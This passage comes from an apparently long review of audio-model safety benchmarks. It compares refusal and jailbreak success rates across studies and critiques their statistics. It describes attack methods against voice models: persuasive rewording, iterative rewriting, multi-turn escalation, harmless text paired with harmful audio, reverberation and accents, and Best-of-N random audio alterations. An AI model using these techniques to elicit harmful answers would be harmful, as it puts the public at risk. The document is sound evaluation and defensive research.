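| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | commercial | December 2024 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | commercial | February 2025 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | commercial | March 2025 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | commercial | May 2025 | 28.9 |
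| Qwen2-Audio | open-weight | 2024 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | open-weight | March 2025 | 51.1 |

For a cascade, the date is that of its newest component.

Every system built on GPT-4o refused nearly always, while no other system refused much more than half the time. Both open-weight Qwen models refused more often than seven of the nine Gemini models, so commercial models did not consistently refuse more than open-weight ones. Google's models also did not improve steadily with each release. The Pro models' refusal rate fell from 51.1% to 26.1% and then rose to 53.3%, while the Flash models stayed between 25% and 32%.

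The remaining answers were not necessarily harmful. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, rarely gave harmful answers in Yang and colleagues' test. *AHELM* gives no attack success rate for these items. The paper reports checking its GPT-4o judge against people, but only on how well an answer matched a reference text, not on whether it was a refusal.

The paper also doesn't list its items or give their number. Its only example is a plain question about removing watermarks from copyrighted images. The scores imply a total of 180 items. Every rate in the table matches a whole number of refusals out of 180 (99.4%, for instance, matches 179), and no other total below 300 fits all the rates.

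The mix of items is harder to establish. The 2024 set contains 30 plain questions and 150 spoken versions of written jailbreaks, for a total of 180, and the code repository for *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* includes commands for converting both groups into audio. But the 30 plain questions in three voices (90 items) and in three fictional framings (another 90) would also make 180. The first mix is somewhat more likely, because the main form of the fictional attack took two turns and *AHELM* allowed one try per item. Still, the matching total is only circumstantial evidence.

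The meaning of the 2025 scores depends on which mix was used. On the first mix, the 2024 app gave harmful answers to 7 plain questions and 5 written jailbreaks, or 12 of 180 items. It could have refused at most 93.3% of the items, so the later GPT-4o systems would be only a few points better. On the second mix, it gave harmful answers to 91 of 180 items and could have refused at most 49.4%, so a later score of 99% would be a large improvement. The published table is not enough to determine whether OpenAI had a large weakness left to fix on these items.

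The researchers planned to keep adding models, but the newest models in the 2025 results are from May of that year. Only one of the eight models in RedVox, Qwen2-Audio, is among the 17 systems, so the two studies can't be compared to estimate how GPT-Realtime-2 or Gemini 3.1 would score on this test.

### Did OpenAI patch the weakness?

*AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have specifically patched the vulnerability that Shen and colleagues demonstrated. This seems plausible because Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publication and then released their code and data, so the company had a warning and, soon afterwards, examples to train on. OpenAI's models also did much better than Google's, which the original attack had not targeted.

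A patch to the audio models isn't needed to explain their refusal rates. In the cascades, GPT-4o receives only a transcript of the recording, and these systems still refused 97.8% to 98.9% of the items. The two full-size GPT-4o Audio snapshots refused 97.8% and 99.4%. If the text model already refuses the questions, an audio model built on a similar text model could inherit those refusals without any special training on spoken attacks.

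OpenAI could still have patched the text model. If the 2024 app was a cascade, any fix would have had to be in that model or in the app's filters, because OpenAI had not yet released the audio models. The cascades in *AHELM* have the same basic design as the app, but they use a text model from six months later and called GPT-4o through the API. The text model and the software around it therefore changed at the same time, and the attack may have changed too, depending on the mix of items.

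Some of the protection also predated the supposed patch, since both 2024 studies found that GPT-4o rejected well-known jailbreak templates from the start. If the written jailbreaks make up 150 of the 180 items, the high scores in 2025 may mostly reflect a safeguard that OpenAI already had in May 2024. The retest might not have included the fictional framing, which was the attack that had worked.

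GPT-4o may also decline more readily in general, whether or not a request is harmful. Another *AHELM* test asks questions about recorded conversations, including some that the recordings don't answer. The October 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o Audio identified 96.7% of these unanswerable questions, but only 12.7% of the questions it called unanswerable really were. The second figure was about 14% for the GPT-4o cascades and 51.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling a question unanswerable is different from refusing it as dangerous, so this is only indirect evidence. But the safety test contains no harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

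Researchers could test the patch hypothesis more fairly by writing a second set of questions that matches the published one in topic and difficulty, then putting both sets to an old and a new version of the model. If refusals rose only on the published set, OpenAI had probably trained on it or blocked it. A similar rise on both sets would suggest generally better safety training. The May 2024 app is no longer available, but anyone who still had access to GPT-4o's original text model could put a speech recogniser in front of it as a reasonable substitute.

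### Two updates compared

The table of 17 systems contains several pairs of versions of the same model. Here the items, settings and judge stay the same and only the version changes, so these pairs are the cleanest evidence about updates in the whole series. The remaining problem is chance. For a refusal rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ items, Wilson's method gives the 95% confidence interval as

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

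This formula works better than the usual "plus or minus" margin when a rate is close to 100%. Newcombe's method combines the intervals for two versions into an interval for the change between them. The results for $n = 180$ are below.

| Model | Earlier version (%) | Later version (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio, October to December 2024 | 97.8 (94.4 to 99.1) | 99.4 (96.9 to 99.9) | +1.7 (−1.2 to +5.0) |
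| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 001 to 002 | 51.1 (43.9 to 58.3) | 26.1 (20.2 to 33.0) | −25.0 (−34.3 to −15.0) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 001 to 002 | 31.7 (25.3 to 38.8) | 26.7 (20.7 to 33.6) | −5.0 (−14.3 to +4.4) |

GPT-4o Audio's refusals rose by three, from 176 to 179. The interval for this change includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small improvement, no change or a slight decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals fell by 45, from 92 to 47, and the interval for that change is far from zero.

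These calculations treat the two versions' responses as separate samples, although both versions received the same items. A paired comparison would be more precise but needs the result for each item. It could not make the difference for GPT-4o Audio statistically significant. Even if the two versions differed only on the three extra refusals, chance would put all three in the same direction a quarter of the time. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand, even under the least favourable pairing of the results.

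A more serious problem is that the 180 items probably repeat the same 30 questions in different forms. If a model responded the same way to every form of a question, the sample would in effect contain only 30 items, and the interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro's fall would run from about 0 to 46 points. The effective sample size is presumably between 30 and 180, so a real fall is likely but its size is uncertain.

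Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 55 items and its experimental predecessor refused 56. Their scores for transcribing clean speech, avoiding bias and detecting toxic speech also differ by no more than 0.002, so they are probably almost the same model. If so, running the test twice on nearly the same model changed the result by only one item.

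The table does not show why Gemini 1.5 Pro refused less after the update. Google may have retrained it to decline fewer requests, perhaps because the earlier version turned away too many harmless ones, or it may have changed the safety filter on its API. Google released the new Pro and Flash versions on the same day, and Flash fell by only 5 points. A filter change applied to both would have had to affect Pro much more than Flash, so retraining seems somewhat more likely.

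Whatever the cause, a developer who tested Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 and then switched to 002 would have had a model that refused about half as many of these items.

### When the old version disappears

In May 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview, the model line with the highest refusal rate in *AHELM*, and replaced it with gpt-audio. The change came partway through the study reported in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can tell from a voice that the speaker is a child. The researchers had played one set of recordings to the old model and then had to continue with the new one, so they could compare the two on identical clips.

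The recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10, who read short scripted sentences. For each clip, the researchers asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times. A model may refuse to guess personal details from a voice, even though these questions are not harmful requests like those in the earlier tests.

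| Question about the same clips | GPT-4o Audio Preview, refused (%) | gpt-audio, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 13? | 94.0 | 100 |
| Over 18? | 96.4 | 100 |
| Estimated age | 81.0 | 65.5 |

On the last question, gpt-audio never gave an age, so its lower refusal rate does not show that it had become more willing to answer. In the 34.5% of attempts that did not end in a refusal, it said it was ready to help and asked for the clip that the researchers had already sent. Across all the recordings of these children, including spontaneous speech and versions with background noise, it refused each of the two yes-or-no questions all 924 times.

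None of the new model's responses described anything audible in a recording, so Stewart and colleagues have no evidence that the audio reached it. They say they cannot rule out a transmission fault, although the API reported no errors. The new model may have been stricter about voices, may have received no audio, or both.

If these recordings had contained harmful requests, the same behaviour would have looked very safe. A model that receives no audio cannot answer a harmful spoken question, so its attack success rate would be 0%. Detecting this fault requires a few harmless clips with known answers, such as a sentence to transcribe, alongside the harmful requests.

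In a clearer case from the same study, the researchers found that an early version of Google's client library, which packages requests for the API, encoded each recording twice, so Gemini 2.5 Flash received an unreadable string of characters. Gemini still gave confident age estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose true average was 7.4. It refused the age question on 16.7% of the clips. After the library was updated, it refused on none, although the model and the recordings had stayed the same.

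Even before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview, the model's refusal rate depended heavily on the recordings. It refused to estimate an age for 81.0% of the scripted clips, but for none of the 30-second clips of spontaneous speech from another group, aged about 8 to 11. When the researchers cut those clips to six seconds, it refused for 6.8% of them.

### Why a later version scores differently

A change in score between two versions can have at least four causes, and more than one may be at work.

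Retraining is the obvious reason results might change between versions. A developer may train the new version to refuse more, or to refuse less because users complained. Retraining may also weaken refusals unintentionally, since Roh and colleagues found that even training on harmless recordings can do so. For open-weight models that researchers run on their own computers, a difference between versions usually has to come from the weights or the settings.

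A filter outside the model can change the result while the weights stay the same. The developer can adjust the filter at any time, even for a dated snapshot, if the snapshot fixes only the model. Identical short refusals to different requests are one sign of a filter, particularly if harmless requests get them too. The 2024 app showed this pattern with the question about one plus one. A model can also be trained to refuse this way, so the pattern alone does not prove that there was a filter.

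The 2024 question set was public for more than eight months before the Stanford-led team began its runs, so developers may have trained their models on it, either deliberately or because it was included in text collected from the internet. A model trained on these questions may refuse them but still answer similar ones, which only a test with new questions can reveal.

Finally, the way a request reaches the model can change. An old model name may start to refer to a new model, as seems to have happened with Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, or a client library may damage the audio while sending it. Stewart and colleagues recommend reporting the exact endpoint, software versions and dates, and repeating tests on a schedule. They also recommend checking that the data sent decodes to the intended recording, which would have caught the fault in Google's library immediately.

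Most of these causes are easier to separate while both versions are still running. A developer can keep both running, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode. Outside researchers can test the old version only while the developer keeps its endpoint open, and the GPT-4o Audio Preview endpoint closed in May 2026.

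## Attacks through wording and conversation

The December 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o Audio, which refused nearly everything in *AHELM*, did much worse on reworded requests. In *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it gave harmful answers to 3.3% of 246 harmful requests spoken in a synthetic voice. When the researchers tried up to 40 persuasive rewordings of each request, it answered 82.9% of the requests harmfully at least once.

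### Persuasion and templates

Peng and colleagues took the 246 requests from four existing collections after removing duplicates and harmless items. They tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A text version of GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Its labels for 180 responses matched human labels almost perfectly (kappa of 0.97).

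The persuasion attack rewrites a request as an appeal that might sway a person, and it succeeds if any of the 40 versions gets a harmful answer. Another attack, AdvWave, uses a second language model to rewrite the request over up to 30 rounds, guided by the target's responses. Peng and colleagues group AdvWave with attacks on sound, but the version in their main results changes only the request's wording before a synthesiser converts it to speech.

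The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Plain, text | Plain, speech | Persuasion, text | Persuasion, speech | AdvWave, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (commercial) | 0.8 | 3.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (commercial) | 4.1 | 5.7 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | 86.6 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| DiVA | 5.3 | 7.7 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 97.6 |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 95.9 | 99.6 |
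| VITA-1.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7 | 19.5 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 99.6 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | 89.4 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 97.6 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 38.6 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 | 84.6 | 91.1 | 98.8 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 100.0 |

For plain speech, the attack success rate averages 4.5% for the two commercial models and 24.9% for the ten open-weight models. Persuasion raises these averages to 83.3% and 91.8%, which shrinks the gap from about 20 points to fewer than 9. Some narrowing is inevitable as rates approach 100%, and allowing 40 tries helps raise them that high. If each try independently had just over a 4% chance of success, at least one of 40 would succeed about 83% of the time.

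AdvWave succeeded less often against the open-weight SpeechGPT than against either commercial model, probably because SpeechGPT understands speech poorly. All the AdvWave figures may be a little high, since the same GPT-4o model guided the rewriting and judged the results.

Peng and colleagues tested three more attacks in both text and speech. One places the request inside nested fictional stories, one inserts it into a ready-made jailbreak template, and one puts examples of harmful answers before it. The next table gives their success rates in percent, with results for the open-weight models averaged.

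| Attack | Open-weight, text | Open-weight, speech | GPT-4o Audio, text | GPT-4o Audio, speech | Gemini 2.0 Flash, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered fiction | 42.4 | 20.5 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 31.7 |
| Template | 38.5 | 19.6 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 12.2 | 72.4 |
| Harmful examples | 18.8 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 66.3 |

Against the open-weight models, the fiction and template attacks succeeded about half as often in speech as in text. Against both commercial models, every attack worked better in speech. The difference may come from how well each model understands speech. The template's success rate against SALMONN fell from 83.3% in text to 8.5% in speech, which suggests that SALMONN could not follow the long recording. A more capable model can follow the whole recording, including the harmful part.

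Gemini's 66.3% rate for harmful examples does not support a general conclusion about its refusals, because the rate varied erratically with the number of examples. It was 1.2% with one example, 65.9% with two and 0.4% with three.

Models differ in how well their refusals of plain harmful requests carry over from text to speech. LLaMA-Omni's attack success rate rose from 9.6% in text to 58.9% in speech, while Qwen2-Audio's hardly changed. In t-SNE plots, LLaMA-Omni's representations of harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster, while Qwen2-Audio's remained separate.

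Peng and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over best from text to speech in models that, like GLM-4-Voice, convert speech into discrete tokens and train on mixed speech and text. The evidence for this is weak. They report two rates for GLM-4-Voice on plain speech, 19.5% and 26.4%, and only the first is close to its text rate of 18.7%. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM also use discrete tokens, but their text and speech rates differ by 9 points for SpeechGPT and 29 for Spirit LM.

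Added guardrails worked much better against plain requests than against persuasion. When Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, the average success rate of plain spoken requests fell from 21.5% to 0.4%, but persuasion still succeeded 82.1% of the time. The best protective instruction, AdaShield, reduced the success rate of persuasion to 57.2% and that of AdvWave to 75.9%. It also lowered the models' accuracy on a spoken quiz by up to 6.3%.

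### Jailbreaks that had already worked in text

*Audio Jailbreak* built its benchmark, AJailBench, from jailbreak texts found in research papers and on sites such as Reddit, and from others generated automatically. It kept 1,495 that had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT's older text models, then used Google's synthesiser to convert them to speech in 118 voices. The paper first appeared in May 2025, so the seven models it tested are older than its conference publication in July 2026 suggests.

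The benchmark uses two main measures of failure. The attack success rate is the percentage of responses that contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals. For the other measure, GPT-4o judges whether each response violates OpenAI's usage policy. The text columns below give results for the text-only counterparts of four models on the same prompts. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

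| Model | Attack success, speech | Attack success, text | Policy violations, speech | Policy violations, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (commercial) | 19.0 | 31.7 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (commercial) | 54.8 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 80.1 |
| SALMONN | 13.7 | – | 57.7 | – |
| DiVA | 75.2 | – | 58.0 | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 55.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 85.2 | 67.7 | 74.7 | 65.8 |
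| SpeechGPT | 94.5 | – | 84.9 | – |

SALMONN had the lowest attack success rate, but more than half of its responses violated the policy. The attack success rate counts an irrelevant response as a successful attack if it contains no apology, and it misses responses that apologize but still give harmful details. The paper also reports a second attack success rate for SALMONN on the same prompts, 35.6%, while the policy violation rates it reports are the same in both places. The judge's verdicts are therefore more reliable.

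By that measure, GPT-4o Audio did best of the seven, even though the researchers had selected prompts that had worked against OpenAI's earlier models. Many of these prompts were public, and OpenAI may have trained later models against prompts like them. Gemini 2.0 Flash came second to last, behind four of the five open-weight models. The 42-point difference between the two commercial models is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst of the seven.

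Both commercial models violated the policy less often in speech than their text versions did, the reverse of the *JALMBench* result. This may be because the researchers selected prompts that had worked when typed, so some loss of effectiveness in any other form is to be expected. *Audio Jailbreak* describes behaviour in text and speech as highly consistent, but the violation rates for the two differ by up to 15 points, and LLaMA-Omni did worse in speech.

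### Several turns instead of one

A user can approach a harmful request gradually over a spoken conversation. VoxSafeBench, a benchmark Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, compares this gradual approach with single-message attacks. Its 26,372 English and Chinese items cover safety, fairness and privacy, and include 8,708 openly harmful requests and 2,756 jailbreaks.

The single-turn attacks disguise a request in one message, for instance through role play, and a few also add urgency or distress to the voice. The multi-turn attacks build up to the request over several exchanges. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, classified each response as a refusal or not, with safe redirection counted as refusal.

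The table gives refusal rates in percent for the English items, with text before the slash and speech after it. GPT-4o Audio did not accept the text-only versions of the items. "Reasoning" marks model versions that work through a problem in writing before answering.

| Model | Openly harmful, text / speech | Single-turn attack, text / speech | Multi-turn attack, text / speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (commercial) | – / 97.0 | – / 20.2 | – / 9.2 |
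| Gemini 3 Flash (commercial) | 89.3 / 92.2 | 17.4 / 47.7 | 12.5 / 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (commercial) | 82.5 / 92.1 | 24.3 / 29.4 | 10.8 / 10.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 / 98.5 | 78.0 / 63.3 | 45.0 / 44.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 / 94.3 | 22.5 / 45.6 | 7.5 / 27.7 |
| MiMo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4 / 95.3 | 13.5 / 23.6 | 11.0 / 15.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 / 98.2 | 43.6 / 44.2 | 12.5 / 19.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6 / 98.4 | 29.2 / 30.9 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

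Every model refused at least 92% of the openly harmful requests in clean speech, and the two Gemini models refused more often in speech than in text. Multi-turn attacks lowered the refusal rate below 28% for every model except Kimi-Audio. Part of this drop may come from the benchmark's requirement that a model refuse at every turn, which gives it more chances to fail in a longer conversation.

Under attack, most models refused more often in speech than in text. Wang and colleagues suggest that models write longer and more detailed unsafe answers to text, but more often give a short refusal to speech. They also report that attacks reduce refusals more in reasoning versions than in standard ones. This holds for the single-turn English attacks above, but in Chinese speech the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni refused more of those attacks than the standard version (56.6% versus 46.3%).

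The open-weight model Kimi-Audio had the highest refusal rate in all three English speech tests, and GPT-4o Audio had the lowest under both kinds of attack. In Chinese speech, however, Kimi-Audio refused only 11.7% of the multi-turn attacks, while MiMo-Audio refused 37.5%.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the single-turn attacks were unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 78.4% of the English text versions but refused only 17.4% when it received them as requests. The gap was smaller for speech, where it flagged 71.6% and refused 47.7%. Failure to recognise harm therefore explains only some of the missed refusals.

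Kimi-Audio showed the opposite pattern, flagging 27.7% of the spoken attacks but refusing 63.3%. A high recognition score is weak evidence that a model can tell attacks from harmless requests, because this test, like the safety test in *AHELM*, contains no harmless ones.

### When only the sound makes a request unsafe

VoxSafeBench includes pairs of spoken prompts with the same words that differ only in the voice or background. For example, a question about using a power drill is ordinary from an adult but calls for a different answer if the speaker sounds like a child. Wang and colleagues removed any item whose words would be a problem on their own. Before each item, they also told the models that the voice and background might matter.

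A response counts as appropriate only if it mentions the cue and then warns the user, declines the request or redirects it. The next table gives the percentage of appropriate responses, with English and Chinese combined. In the last column, a user asks about something private while other people are talking nearby.

| Model | Child speaking | Slurred speech | Child in background | People talking in background |
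|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (commercial) | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (commercial) | 49.3 | 40.3 | 32.8 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (commercial) | 39.5 | 76.1 | 42.5 | 94.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| MiMo-Audio | 4.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 20.3 |
| MiMo-Audio, reasoning | 2.0 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 18.5 | 25.9 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

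The commercial models differ widely. With people talking in the background, Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately 94.3% of the time and GPT-4o Audio 8.3%. Failure to hear the voices explains only part of GPT-4o Audio's low score, because it detected background speech in 57.5% of cases when asked directly. Gemini 3 Pro usually gave a warning and then answered anyway, which the benchmark accepts in privacy cases.

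The gap between recognising a cue and using it was even clearer in Qwen3-Omni, which recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. When Wang and colleagues stated the cue in the text, for example by adding that the speaker was a child, the reasoning version improved from 18.5% to 58.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 39.5% to 85.0%.

Models had more trouble with anger, and none responded appropriately more than 20% of the time when an angry speaker asked about a dangerous tool. Stating the anger in words raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to only 32.0%, so it often failed to calm the speaker even when told of the anger.

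Most of the voices are synthetic, but using human recordings for four conditions changed average results by at most 3.2 points. The rule that a response must name the cue is strict, since a model that gave a child a cautious answer without mentioning the child's age would get no credit.

### Harmless text with harmful audio

A user can also split a request between text and audio so that the text looks innocent. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) automated this attack. Its system pairs a harmless written question with a recording of speech or other sound that supplies the harmful context, then revises the pair up to 30 times based on the target's responses.

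The test used the 520 harmful goals in AdvBench. An attempt counted as a success only if its text passed a safety check, the recording was recognized correctly, and the model gave a harmful answer based on what it heard. Llama Guard 3 made the final judgement, but a different classifier guided the revisions, so the attack could not adapt to its final judge, unlike AdvWave in *JALMBench*.

He and colleagues also ran prompts from AJailBench and *JALMBench* under the same rules. The table gives success rates in percent and the average number of revisions.

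| Model | *ARENA* | AJailBench prompts | *JALMBench* prompts | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 (open-weight) | 87.9 | 31.2 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-Audio (commercial) | 75.4 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio (open-weight) | 71.5 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio (open-weight) | 68.1 | 25.3 | 10.7 | 12.5 |

The scoring exaggerates *ARENA*'s advantage over the older prompts as an attack. The safety check rejected about 31% of the AJailBench prompts and 75% of the *JALMBench* prompts based on their text alone, and these counted as failed attacks even if the model would have answered harmfully.

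GPT-Audio's rate falls within the range of the open-weight models. With 520 goals, its difference from Qwen2-Audio is small enough to be due to chance, but its 7.3-point difference from MiMo-Audio is probably larger than chance would produce. MiMo-Audio also needed the most revisions on average.

MiMo-Audio may resist attacks partly because it misidentifies recordings, which makes an attack fail. When He and colleagues tried up to 16 versions of the same environmental sound, the success rate against it rose from 49% to 85%. More tries would raise any model's rate, but the increase is large enough to suggest that some earlier attacks failed only because the model misidentified the sound.

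Commercial and open-weight models share some weaknesses. Attacks that *ARENA* developed against the three open-weight models worked on GPT-Audio 41.0% to 52.2% of the time without further revision. An attacker could therefore prepare on a freely available model, where the commercial developer would not see the failed attempts.

### Are commercial models safer?

Commercial models are not always safer than open-weight models. GPT-Audio does worse than at least one open-weight model, and so does Gemini 2.0 Flash on AJailBench. Commercial models may still be safer on average, but the four studies together test only five of them, from two companies, which is too few to tell. *ARENA* tests only one.

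In *JALMBench*, the two commercial models complied least often with harmful requests in plain speech. This result matters for someone who simply asks an assistant for something dangerous. For a persistent attacker, the effort required is more relevant, and *ARENA* needed about as many revisions for GPT-Audio as for the open-weight models.

None of the four studies tested GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Live, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live or Alexa+. All four used models through APIs or ran them locally, so they did not test the guardrails of finished apps. Some of those guardrails might end a multi-turn attack before the harmful request arrives.

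## Attacks through voice, language and sound

A speaker can also change how a request sounds without changing its wording. The transcript in a cascaded system may stay the same, but an end-to-end model also receives the sound. Much of this variation occurs without an attack, since ordinary callers have accents, get upset and phone from echoing rooms.

### Language and accent

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested five open-weight models that had refused nearly all harmful spoken requests in an earlier benchmark. They translated the 520 English AdvBench requests into five other languages, used a speech synthesiser to read all six versions, and added artificial reverberation to the recordings. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses.

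The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five models. The figure for typed French input is calculated from the published averages.

| Language | Typed | Spoken | Spoken, with reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 2.0 | 17.6 |
| French | 3.5 | 4.8 | 31.5 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 5.4 | 32.6 |
| German | 3.9 | 12.3 | 41.6 |
| Italian | 4.1 | 6.5 | 40.5 |
| Portuguese | 6.1 | 6.3 | 38.0 |
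| Average | 3.9 | 6.2 | 33.6 |

Translation changes the words, so we need the typed column to separate the effect of language from that of speech. Speech tripled the success rate in German but made almost no difference in English and Portuguese. Across all six languages, speech succeeded 1.6 times as often as text. The paper's abstract gives a ratio of 3.1 for multilingual speech, but that figure is for German alone.

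English had the lowest rate in every column, which fits the RedVox results.

Roh and colleagues tested the effect of accent by comparing two groups of synthetic voices reading English. Voices trained on English as spoken in places such as Kenya, Singapore and Australia had an average attack success rate of 2.5%, close to the 2.0% for an American voice. Voices trained on a different language, such as Japanese or Arabic, averaged 11.4%.

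The paper calls the first group "natural" and the second "synthetic", although a machine produced both. A voice built for Japanese may mispronounce English in ways that no Japanese speaker would, so the higher rate may be due more to strange audio than to a foreign accent. Results from the human recordings in RedVox support this explanation. Savoldi and colleagues found little effect of non-native accent in five of their eight models, though they had so few native English speakers that they could have missed a small difference.

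Reverberation had a much larger effect than accent. It raised the average to 35.4% for the first group of voices and 34.7% for the second, which almost eliminated the difference between them. The paper also reports a rise from 4.0% to 61.25% on the open-weight model MERaLiON for a Kenyan-accented voice with a second form of reverberation. The accent explains little of this rise, because MERaLiON's rate was between 52% and 61% for all six accents in that group under the same conditions.

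Even reverberation modelled on an ordinary room added 23 points to the average across the six languages. Some of the increase may come from confused responses, because Llama Guard 3 classified responses as safe or unsafe without checking whether they answered the request. The study included no commercial models.

### Emotion and delivery

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether audio language models, like people, comply more readily with a confident or friendly voice. They used a speech synthesiser that follows instructions about delivery to produce five styles based on persuasion research, including an authoritative one and a friendly one. They tested two commercial models, GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Omni.

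In the main comparison, every voice read the same jailbreak, which hides a request inside layers of fiction. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three collections of requests. The last column shows the average when using the style that worked best on each collection.

| Model | Neutral voice | Average of five styles | Best style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime (commercial) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 |
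| Gemini 2.0 Flash (commercial) | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (open-weight) | 61.5 | 75.5 | 80.3 |

Yu and colleagues report that delivery raises the rate by 10 to 20 points. That roughly matches the last column for two of the models, but choosing the best of five styles after the test exaggerates the effect. On average, a style added 7 points for GPT-4o Realtime, 14 for Qwen2.5-Omni and almost nothing for Gemini, which already answered most of the requests.

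The figure for Qwen2.5-Omni is also uncertain because the paper gives two rates for the neutral voice on AdvBench, 56.2% and 80.3%. The rate with the most effective style was 84.6%, so the gain was either about 28 or about 4 percentage points.

Without a jailbreak, the way a request was spoken made little difference. An urgent voice raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 1.0% to 1.6% for GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% for Gemini. With 300 requests, that is about two more harmful answers from GPT-4o Realtime and four more from Gemini, which could easily be chance. An angry or pleading caller who makes a plain request for something dangerous would therefore probably get the same refusal as a calm one, at least from these two models.

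The paper's headline rate of 98.26%, for Gemini on AdvBench, came from combining vocal delivery with AdvWave's repeated rewording. AdvWave already reached 89.61% with a standard voice.

A test with human speakers gave similar results but covered only 20 requests. Each of the two commercial models gave harmful answers to two more requests in the authoritative style than in plain speech.

On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 98.9% of the fictional jailbreaks when they were written and at most 84.6% when they were spoken. Yu and colleagues found that the model refused in only 13.1% of the unsuccessful spoken attempts. In the rest, it stopped early, repeated itself or did both.

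Feng and colleagues summarise an experiment by some of their own team in which moderately expressed emotion in the speaker's voice led to higher attack success rates. They also cite work in which changing the speaker's apparent age and gender substantially weakened refusals.

### Trying again

An attacker whose first recording fails can send another. If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

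$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ tries fail. With a 2% chance of success per try, ten tries succeed at least once about 18% of the time, and 100 tries about 87% of the time.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how well repeated attempts work as a jailbreak. People recorded 159 harmful requests, and software randomly changed qualities such as speed, pitch and background sound. The researchers sent up to 7,200 versions of each request. They turned off the optional safety filter in Google's API, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

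The attack success rate reached 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o Realtime and 87% for the open-weight DiVA. People checked every response the automatic judge flagged, but they counted a response as harmful even if it gave only part of the information. Google and OpenAI have since released several generations of successors, so these rates are out of date. The way they rose with more attempts is more likely to hold for later models.

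Randomly altering a recording worked better than repeating it unchanged. After 500 tries, altered recordings had succeeded with three times as many requests as unaltered ones for GPT-4o Realtime, and 4.75 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But when Hughes and colleagues sent altered recordings that had worked once again, they got a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average.

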